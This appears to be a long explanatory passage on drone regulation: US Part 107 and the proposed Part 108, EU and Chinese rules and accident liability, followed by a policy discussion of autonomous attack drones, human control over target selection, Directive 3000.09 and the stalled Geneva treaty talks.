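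Under Part 107, the person responsible for the flight is the remote pilot in command, who must pass an FAA knowledge test but not a flying test. The remote pilot has final authority over the flight and must be able to direct the drone well enough to keep it within the rules. Someone without a certificate may work the controls only if the remote pilot can take over immediately. The drone may fly an uploaded route, but it must still accept commands after take-off, however well it avoids obstacles.

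The pilot, or an observer working with the pilot, must also be able to see the drone without binoculars. Rupprecht Law calculates that an object 9 inches (23 cm) across is visible as a dot at 2,578 feet (786 metres). The viewer must be able to tell the drone's attitude, height and direction of flight, which a dot doesn't show. By the same calculation, the half-metre tower drone shrinks to a dot at about 1.7 km, so its operator stops meeting this requirement well before the drone reaches the tower at 3 km.

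The FAA can waive the rules that a drone must stay in sight and that a pilot may fly only one at a time, but not the requirement that the pilot be able to direct the aircraft. A waiver also can't authorise paid deliveries of other people's goods out of sight, so delivery companies have had to get certified as small airlines.

The pilot is easy to hold to account. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, remote pilots must show their certificate and identification to the FAA, accident investigators, transport security staff or any police officer who asks. This works well when one person flies one drone, but a supervisor with ten drones could have the same legal authority over each while watching only one or two at a time.

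### From a pilot to a company

The FAA published its Part 108 proposal on 7 August 2025 to make BVLOS flights routine instead of approving them through individual waivers. The FAA's fact sheet gives a maximum weight of 1,320 lb (600 kg) including payload, so the rules would cover much more than small drones. Companies would need a permit for lower-risk flights or a certificate for higher-risk ones.

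Pilot Institute, a US drone-training school, describes the two main jobs. An operations supervisor would be, in the FAA's words, "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation" of all the company's drones, but would not normally handle them. A flight coordinator would watch the drones during flight and could be in charge of several at once. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, according to Holland & Knight's legal summary (2025).

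Pilot Institute quotes the FAA's explanation that, as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". This fairly describes delivery fleets, but it doesn't show how much training the remaining role needs. A flight coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the particular model of drone, and another five hours every 12 months to stay current. The company would decide whether the supervisor was qualified. The government would check both people's backgrounds for security threats, but it would not test the flight coordinator's knowledge of weather or airspace.

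DroneXL (2025) reports that Pilot Institute, in its formal comment, contrasted this with the rules for airline dispatchers, who help plan and monitor flights and need a certificate and 200 hours of training at an approved school. Pilot Institute wanted flight coordinators to hold a Part 107 certificate with an extra rating for autonomous BVLOS flight. It sells drone training, so it has a financial interest in such a requirement, but a standard test would at least stop a company from designing a course that everyone passes.

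Under the proposal, the manufacturer's manual would give a ratio of drones to people, rather than a single limit applying to all drones. According to Autonomy Global (2025), the company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person could manage safely in normal and emergency conditions. The emergency requirement matters most because one storm can leave a whole fleet needing help at once.

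Permits would limit an operation to 100 aircraft for package delivery and 25 for aerial surveys, which include inspections like the tower flight. Staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with at least ten hours' rest in every 24. The limits on hours protect against tiredness, but not the lapses of attention that set in much earlier in a quiet shift.

### Commands instead of controls

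Part 108 would also have flight coordinators give high-level commands through automated systems instead of steering the drone, which the FAA calls simplified user interaction. Pilot Institute explains that the drone itself would have to stay stable in bad weather and after equipment failures. AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* describes this as shifting the burden of safety from the pilot's judgement to design requirements, operational controls and automated safeguards.

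*FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a review of the comments by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that industry groups and many operators objected that the proposal effectively ruled out direct control by a pilot. They argued that this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground companies that rely on skilled pilots. The proposal would also stop the FAA from issuing new BVLOS waivers under Part 107, so a company that flies by hand out of sight could not continue under the old rules once its waiver ran out.

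For a large delivery fleet, the FAA has the better argument, because a supervisor can't react in time to steer even one drone past a cable, let alone several at once.

The critics have the better argument about the tower. The drone's operator steers by camera near the wires, because the drone can't reliably detect them, and flies by hand if the drone loses its position fix. With simplified controls, the drone would have to handle both situations itself or be limited to flights where neither could arise. A command such as "move half a metre left" might be enough for the photography, but it requires an accurate position, which the drone doesn't have after losing its fix.

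Opponents disagree about what to keep. A counter-proposal published by DroneXL (2025) would leave Part 108 largely unchanged but also let certificated pilots fly low-risk missions manually or on simple preset routes. Drone U's *Part 108* calls for a manual override in degraded conditions but favours approving organisations over certifying individual pilots. The drone company DroneUp opposes removing the remote pilot at all and considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous term that falls short of established standards. The FAA could require manual controls without requiring a pilot certificate, or the reverse.

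A separate route for one pilot flying one drone seems the best answer. It would leave the fleet rules unchanged and allow hand-flown inspections until drones can detect wires well enough to make hand-flying unnecessary.

### Who has to get out of the way

The proposal would also change who gives way to whom. Drones currently yield to all piloted aircraft. AOPA (2025), the private pilots' association, quotes the proposed wording, under which a Part 108 drone "has the right-of-way over other aircraft in flight unless" an exception applies. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a follow-up notice, lists four. The drone would have to yield if the piloted aircraft was:

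- broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device
- in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds many of the busier airports
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

Anywhere else, a helicopter that broadcast nothing would have to avoid the drone.

AOPA's main objection is that right of way usually depends on how easily an aircraft can manoeuvre. A balloon has priority over an aeroplane because it can hardly steer. Most small drones can stop, hover or drop more abruptly than almost any piloted aircraft, so by that principle they should give way. AOPA would accept a few exceptions near the ground, such as for a drone hovering beside a structure to inspect it.

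It also argues that pilots probably could not comply. It cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University of piloted aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The estimated chance of spotting a small drone was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for the kind that hobbyists fly. In the tower example, if a helicopter flies at 60 metres per second towards a drone flying at 10, the drone first becomes visible as a dot about 25 seconds before they meet, and only if the pilot is looking at the right spot.

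The FAA would require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. In a passage AOPA quotes, the FAA reasons that low-flying aircraft near airports are most concentrated in Class B and C airspace. AOPA replies that aircraft there usually have to broadcast their position, and that those that don't broadcast are at least as likely to be elsewhere, spraying crops, landing on lakes or inspecting power lines. This is a good point, because a sensor for such aircraft is most useful where they are common.

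Under the proposal, a drone could fly as a "shielded operation" within 50 feet (15 metres) of a power line, bridge or similar structure with the owner's permission, on the assumption that piloted aircraft seldom go there. AOPA reads the proposal as giving drones complete right of way in these areas. However, the aircraft most likely to come near the tower drone is a helicopter inspecting the same line.

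Other pilots' groups also objected. In *Part 108*, the helicopter association VAI wanted piloted aircraft always to have priority. NAAA, which represents crop-spraying pilots, said in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many provisions "severely endanger" low-flying aircraft. DLA Piper reports another complaint, that drones would be barred from transmitting ADS-B Out, so pilots who had bought the equipment to see traffic still wouldn't see the drones. NBAA (2025), which represents business aviation, suggested small portable transmitters for all aircraft, including drones, and argued that these would make the shielded-area rule unnecessary.

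The drone industry generally welcomed the proposal. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, its trade association, AUVSI, criticised the existing "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" for limiting growth. Aerospace America found that companies already flying worried about what equipment they would need to stay clear of other aircraft. In a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Furchtgott-Roth argued that the FAA's safety margins were strong and that its safeguards had notable redundancy.

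Much of this argument is about who pays for the equipment. Either all piloted aircraft could carry transmitters, or all drones could carry sensors that detect aircraft without them. The FAA said it considered requiring ADS-B Out on piloted aircraft below 500 feet (about 150 metres) but rejected the idea because of the cost. Some commenters called the sensors too expensive and unproven. AOPA wants drone companies to pay because they are the newcomers. The proposed right-of-way rule spares both sides much of the expense, but it relies on pilots seeing small drones, which is the least reliable method.

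The FAA counted roughly 3,100 comments, more than half of which discussed right of way. (The official record of the proposal lists 1,025,014 comments (FAA, 2025). The totals may differ because one count treats a mass mailing as a single comment and the other counts every copy.) In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments for 14 days, until 11 February. Its seven questions were about devices other than ADS-B Out that could make piloted aircraft detectable, including how soon they could be on sale and whether they should warn the pilot when they stop working. None was about what sensors drones should carry. This suggests the FAA was leaning towards cheap transmitters in cockpits, though the questions did not commit it to that.

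DLA Piper had expected a final rule by about March or April 2026, based on the timetable in an executive order. On 3 December 2026, Ryan reported that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. Until a final rule takes effect, Part 107 and its waivers continue to apply, and drones must still yield to other aircraft.

### Europe and China

EU Regulation 2019/947 sorts drone flights by risk into three categories. The open category, which needs no advance permission, covers drones under 25 kg that stay below 120 metres and normally within sight. The remote pilot must be able to keep control of the drone except when the link fails, so this category excludes flights in which no pilot can intervene. An uploaded route is allowed if the pilot can interrupt it.

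In the specific category, the aviation authority can approve a flight with no pilot able to intervene, usually after a SORA assessment. The operator must still allocate the pilot's usual tasks, such as checking the conditions before take-off and avoiding collisions during the flight. The tower inspection would fall in this category because the drone flies out of sight, whether or not anyone could override it.

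The certified category is for the riskiest flights, such as those that carry passengers. The aircraft and the operator both need certification, and the remote pilot needs a licence "where applicable", which allows for aircraft that have no remote pilot.

EU law also uses the word "pilot" more broadly than the US proposal. In the EU, a person who monitors an automatic flight and can change its course at any time is a remote pilot. A Part 108 flight coordinator who could redirect a drone would probably qualify, so a person doing the same job could be a pilot under EU law but not under the US proposal.

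China's weight classes for drones also depend on whether a human can intervene. Under interim regulations in force since January 2024, a small drone must weigh no more than 25 kg at take-off and allow a human to take control at any point in the flight. The lighter classes also require this override. A 1 kg drone without it would fall into the medium class, which otherwise consists mostly of aircraft between 25 and 150 kg, and would need an airworthiness approval that small drones don't need.

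China's licensing rules are looser by comparison. Pilots don't need a licence for drones in the lighter classes, which go up to 7 kg at take-off. They don't need one for ordinary crop spraying either, even with a much heavier aircraft, but the manufacturer has to train and test them. The manufacturer knows the aircraft best, but it also loses a sale if the buyer fails.

| Rules | Who is mainly responsible | What a human must be able to do |
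|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 | The remote pilot | Direct the drone, and see it unless the FAA waives this |
| Proposed US Part 108 | The company, through its operations supervisor | Give high-level commands |
| EU open category | The operator and the remote pilot | Keep control unless the link fails |
| EU specific category | The operator | Intervene, unless the authority approves a flight without this |
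| EU certified category | The certified operator | Depends on the certification |
| China, up to 25 kg | The operator and the person flying | Take control at any time, or the drone moves to a stricter class |

### Who pays after an accident

If the tower drone hits a wire and falls on a walker, aviation authorities can fine the operator or withdraw its permission to fly. But the walker's compensation depends mostly on the general law of negligence and defective products.

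In the US, liability is mainly a matter of state law. The walker would probably sue the inspection company first, since employers are normally liable for careless work by their employees. The company itself can also be negligent, for example by assigning one person too many drones or by having no procedure to halt departures after a crash like the first one at Tolleson.

The supervisor could also be personally liable, but the walker would have to show that reasonable care would have prevented the injury. That is difficult if the alert came too late to act on, and much easier if the tablet had shown a low battery for five minutes.

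The manufacturer is liable if a defect in the drone, such as a bad part, an unsafe design or a missing warning, caused the injury. Someone injured because of the landing software on Amazon's drones in Oregon would have had a strong case about design. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the operator misused the product, and the propeller maker made a similar argument after Manna's 2022 accident.

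A separate software supplier is harder to hold liable. US courts have not settled whether software by itself counts as a product, though software built into a drone is part of one. The supplier's contract with the manufacturer may determine who ultimately pays. Amazon designs, updates and flies its own aircraft, so an injured person has one obvious company to sue, but a small inspection firm may use one company's drone, another's autopilot and a third's obstacle detection, and each of those companies can blame the others.

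A new EU product liability directive will soon make software suppliers easier to sue. It expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that their updates introduce. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who contribute to an autopilot generally wouldn't be liable, but a company that sold a drone containing their code still could be. The owner of the power line couldn't use the directive, because it covers only claims by individuals.

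In Britain, the Civil Aviation Act 1982 generally makes an aircraft's owner pay for damage on the ground without proof of negligence. The rule appears to cover drones, and a few US states have similar laws. This kind of liability suits unattended flight because the victim doesn't have to work out whether a person or a program made the mistake. The owner can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

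A right to compensation is worth little if the operator can't pay. China requires liability insurance for commercial drone flights, but Part 107 requires none.

Part 108 would affect these lawsuits without deciding them, because courts often treat a broken safety rule as evidence of negligence. A company that gave a coordinator more drones than the manual allowed would have a hard time defending itself. The right-of-way rule could likewise count against a helicopter pilot who hit a drone, even if the pilot had almost no chance of seeing it.

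Most of these cases depend on what the drone and the supervisor were doing in the last minute of the flight. Part 107 requires a report to the FAA within ten days if an accident causes a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other people's property, but it doesn't require a flight log. Most autopilots record one anyway, but the memory card may burn if the battery catches fire, and nothing obliges a hobby pilot to keep the log.

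Part 108 would require far more records and reports. According to Pilot Institute, operators would report total flight data monthly, and manufacturers would store flight data for two years. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* adds training documents, maintenance histories, software records and reports of every loss of control. These would help investigators find a worn part or a faulty update. Neither account mentions a log of the coordinator's alerts and screen display, which a coordinator accused of reacting too slowly would need as evidence.

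The company would usually hold any such record, which puts an injured person, and sometimes the company's own employee, at a disadvantage. Under the new EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A manufacturer that keeps no useful log may therefore find it harder to defend a drone that worked properly.

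## Armed drones and human control over the use of force

Civil aviation rules are meant to keep drones from hurting anyone, but attack drones are designed to kill people or destroy equipment. The most serious task a human can hand over to an attack drone is choosing what to attack.

### Flying, following and choosing

Reports about "autonomous" attack drones often merge three functions:

- **Flying without a link.** The drone gets to an area by itself, much as the tower drone gets home after its radio fails.
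- **Terminal guidance.** A person picks out a target, such as a particular truck, and the drone follows it for the last part of the flight.
- **Target selection.** A person or the software identifies the individual target, or the specific group of targets, to attack.

A military can automate a drone's flying and terminal guidance while a human still selects the target. Suppose a pilot sees a truck on the video, marks it and orders the attack. The radio link then fails, and the drone follows the truck and hits it on its own, but the pilot chose the target. If the pilot had sent the drone to patrol a square kilometre and hit any truck it found, the drone would have chosen the target, even with a perfect radio link.

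The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, although it may find, identify and track possible targets and guide itself to the chosen one. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks as a target, but not a model of tank, so an order to destroy every tank of one model in a valley leaves the selection to the weapon.

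The operator's choice of target also becomes outdated as the drone flies. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 500 metres in 25 seconds, but 5 km takes more than four minutes. In that time, the driver of a targeted truck could surrender or a bus could pull up beside it, and without a link nobody can call off the attack. Terminal guidance therefore preserves human control much better over a short distance than over a long one.

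### Why jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts a drone's radio link near the target. Apart from fibre-optic control, the main remedy is to let the drone finish the attack alone.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Jamming was only one of the causes. The following month Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a think tank in Washington, wrote that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need fewer than two drones per hit on average, down from nearly seven. Both estimates draw on Ukrainian military and industry sources rather than controlled trials, so they are better evidence that the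 improvement is large than of its exact size.

The figures for interceptors, drones that shoot down other drones, are less well supported. A photo caption in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, gives success rates "as high as 95%" with AI assistance and attributes nearly 30% of aerial kills to interceptors. It cites no source for either figure, and 95% is a maximum rather than an average.

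Bondar's figures support automating the flight and the final approach but not the choice of target, because a drone can get the improvement they show after a human has chosen the target. Jamming is a reason to let the drone choose only when the pilot loses the video feed before finding anything to attack.

In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, craigssmith writes that the gap between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons is narrower than most policymakers have wanted to admit. According to *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade use Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat. The company belongs to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The software helps the drone recognise a target, lock on and strike, and the drone can work with or without a pilot.

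### Reports of attacks without a human choice

The UN's Panel of Experts on Libya started the public argument with its March 2021 report. The panel wrote that in 2020 the Tripoli government's forces pursued commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with drones and with autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a quadcopter of about 7 kg made by the Turkish company STM. It said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator, and called this "fire, forget and find".

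The panel established that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that had selected its own target, or explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. A drone attacking without a data connection could also be using terminal guidance to reach a target that a human had picked. STM's chief executive later said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. He had a commercial reason to say so, but the panel published no evidence that disproves his claim.

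New Scientist published a much more explicit claim on 10 June 2026 (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, described a trial near Bakhmut in about 2024. According to *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, a Ukrainian unit programmed ten quadcopters to fly three to five kilometres to a set part of the front and then search for targets. The drones sent back no video, and nobody could contact them. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that "a couple of soldiers" and a truck had been hit.

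If this account is accurate, the drones selected the people to attack within an area that humans had chosen. But Kokhanovskyy was not there, and UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence. A later inspection can show that soldiers are dead, but in a battle it can't easily show which weapon killed them. On the other hand, he claimed less than a salesman would be expected to. He described a test that his side never extended, and AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that his company has not repeated the claim. The account is plausible but unconfirmed, and the unit's launch records and the inspection video could settle much of it.

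LB.ua reports another case, in which a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. An analysis of the debris reportedly showed that the drone had chosen the target itself, though the article's introduction doesn't say who did the analysis. Debris can reveal a camera, a processor and perhaps the software, which would show what the drone was able to do, but it is harder to rule out that someone had picked the petrol station before launch.

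*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reports a Swedish test in which a drone chose a target and bombed it. The drone relied on a map that a human had drawn, so a person decided where it could attack but not what. The claim is easier to believe because this was a test rather than a battle. But the choice was made in software, and outsiders depend on the developers to explain how it was made and what else the drone could have chosen. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, because by the reasoning behind the rule of three, it rules out only failure rates above 95%.

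None of these reports shows that such attacks are common. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026), a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in September that Russia and Ukraine had both deployed semi-autonomous drones, but that fully autonomous ones did not yet dominate the battlefield. McAuliffe considers it plausible that there will be hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones within a few years.

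### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". A commander could arguably meet the requirement by choosing the area, the type of target and the time limit, and letting the machine select individual targets.

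Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, and that it ends the engagement or prompts the operator for input if it can't. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

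The main exemption from these approvals is for supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or drones against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only equipment as targets. An American interceptor that chose which incoming drone to hit could therefore qualify if an operator could stop it. Drones that hunted soldiers, like those in Kokhanovskyy's account, would need both approvals.

The Pentagon describes the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, said that the directive did not require this and that the phrase never appeared in the department's policy. The 2023 text doesn't contain the phrase either,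 and its definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes those that need no further operator input.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, so parts of the 2023 text may have changed. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and an annual review of the directive. It also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Taken literally, that would exclude any drone that attacks after losing its link. It would also exclude many ordinary homing missiles, so the intended meaning is probably looser.

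Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed, warning in a letter to the defence secretary that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians (Gallego, 2026). He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would close its bases to US forces. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS he was less worried about an update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to put the human role into law.

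Congress was working on rules for autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate judgment but, according to NOTUS, doesn't explain what that judgment would involve. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This addition is sensible because, if software writes the target list and an operator sends drones to each entry, every drone is semi-autonomous under the directive even though the software may have done most of the selecting.

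Ukraine's position is less clear. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify the target in the final stages of interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both can be true if the rules are narrow operating instructions, which would be easier to change than a law.

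### The Red Cross proposal and the vote in Geneva

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the kinds of target, on the area, duration and scale of use, and on use near civilians. It also wants a human to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

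The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is its largest difference from the US directive. The ban would make the drones Kokhanovskyy described illegal, however well they performed. An interceptor that selects incoming drones over an empty field could be legal under both the ICRC's proposal and the directive's exemption.

Most governments want some kind of international rule on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for more talks on them. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and 15 states abstained. But the main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where all 128 parties have to agree.

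The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, says more than 100 states had pushed for a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led an effort to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Russia objected and did not change its position after an all-night session. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny had reported that the US, like Russia, was seeking to block binding rules.

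The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that talks will continue until 2028. This is the first time in 13 years of discussion that governments have agreed to write rules, but Russia or any other party can still block the text or insist that it be non-binding.

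Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the US joined neither ban and would probably stay out of this one. A treaty without them would still affect what its members buy and what their companies can sell, but it would not directly restrict Russia's use of drones in Ukraine.

### Who answers for a wrong target

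Opponents of machine selection argue that nobody can be properly accountable when a machine selects and kills someone without human confirmation. Small Wars Journal (2026) asks whether the programmer, the commander who launched the machine, or the government that permitted the test would be responsible.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. This principle works well for a commander who sends drones into a village knowing that they will attack everything they see.

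It works less well for an error that nobody expected. Suppose a weapon passes every test and then attacks a farmer carrying a long tool. A war crime generally requires intent or something close to it, and the commander may have had good reason to trust the weapon. The state may still owe compensation, but no individual would be guilty. An honest mistake by a human soldier can have the same result, but autonomous weapons could make it more common because one software error can affect every drone that runs the same software.

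Evidence is also hard to obtain. A civilian drone's log can help investigators establish what happened, but an attack drone usually destroys its own memory, and one without a link can't transmit a copy first. In the Bakhmut case, even the people who launched the drones had to send others to find out what they had hit.

### Telling soldiers from civilians

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. McAuliffe worries that pressure to deploy more autonomous drones will displace human decisions about whom to spare and how much force is proportionate.

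How often a weapon kills civilians depends on both its accuracy and where it is used. Suppose a weapon's software correctly identifies 95% of soldiers and mistakes 1% of civilians for soldiers, and the weapon attacks everyone identified as a soldier.

| People in the area | Soldiers attacked | Civilians attacked | Civilians as a share of those attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 soldiers, no civilians | 9.5 | 0 | 0% |
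| 10 soldiers, 190 civilians | 9.5 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 10 soldiers, 1,990 civilians | 9.5 | 19.9 | 68% |

The software is equally accurate in all three places. If a stretch of the front really is empty of civilians, a human who limits the drone to it therefore protects civilians better than a modest improvement in the software would. This supports the ICRC's proposed limits on place and duration, though confining the drone doesn't help a soldier who is trying to surrender there.

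Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that humans make terrible mistakes too. NOTUS reports that the US mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that US records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Human involvement didn't prevent the strike, but a machine working from the same records would have made the same mistake, so the case supports better information more than letting machines select targets. Nobody has published error rates for humans and machines selecting targets under the same conditions, and without them neither side can show that its approach would kill fewer civilians.

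Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons because frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. His statement is more credible because he was turning down business. It applies less to small drones, whose computers can't run such models and which would use simpler software trained to recognise a few kinds of target.

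A human who approves a machine's suggestions isn't necessarily a safeguard. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a fast and seemingly authoritative machine. He is right about the pressure, and people who supervise dependable automation do check it less. But his criticism applies much less to a pilot who finds a truck on the video than to one who has three seconds to approve a box that software has drawn around it, because the first pilot is under much less pressure to defer. Militaries can also give operators more time and better pictures, and can test them with deliberately wrong suggestions.

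### Speed and survival

There is a good case for letting machines select targets when humans don't have time to. If attack drones approach a base at 50 metres per second and a radar detects them 5 km away, the defenders have 100 seconds. If one person needs ten seconds per drone, the time NASA's pilots took to respond to an urgent alert, that person could deal with about ten drones but not thirty. The targets are machines, so a wrong choice is less likely to kill anyone, though an interceptor could still hit a friendly or civilian aircraft.

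The Bakhmut trial relied on autonomy because the drones lacked a link to an operator. Speed was not the reason, since a flight of three to five kilometres at 15 metres per second takes three to six minutes, which is plenty of time for a human to choose a target.

The remaining argument is that a country may need autonomous weapons to survive. "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," Hoskins said, and he expects this to conflict with international law to some extent. A government that is losing soldiers every day has good reason to resent lectures from countries at peace. If jamming keeps its pilots from seeing any targets, an autonomous attack may be the only kind it can make, and a ban would take that option away.

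However, governments wrote the laws of war for countries at war, many of them fighting for survival. Ukraine also gets most of the known benefit without giving up the human choice, since Bondar's fivefold improvement comes from navigation. A drone that attacks everyone in an area also endangers the side that launched it, because its own scouts, wounded and prisoners may be there. Other forces will copy a weapon that works, so if Ukraine used such drones against trenches, Russia could use them against towns. The Zaporizhzhia strike may be an early example.

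A reasonable compromise would let machines select drones, missiles and perhaps vehicles as targets in places without civilians, but let only humans select people. It resembles the ICRC's proposal and overlaps with the US exemptions. A defender would have to give up some attacks on infantry under heavy jamming, but would keep nearly all of its air defence.

The compromise would be difficult to enforce. A drone like the Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot, so an inspector couldn't tell from the drone how a unit had used it. A software update could also quickly remove the human's role. Inspectors would have more evidence if the rules required each unit to record who selected each target, when, and from which image. The ground station can keep that record even if the drone later loses its link and destroys itself. A unit could falsify the record, but if it had none for a strike that killed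 people, its commander would have to explain why.
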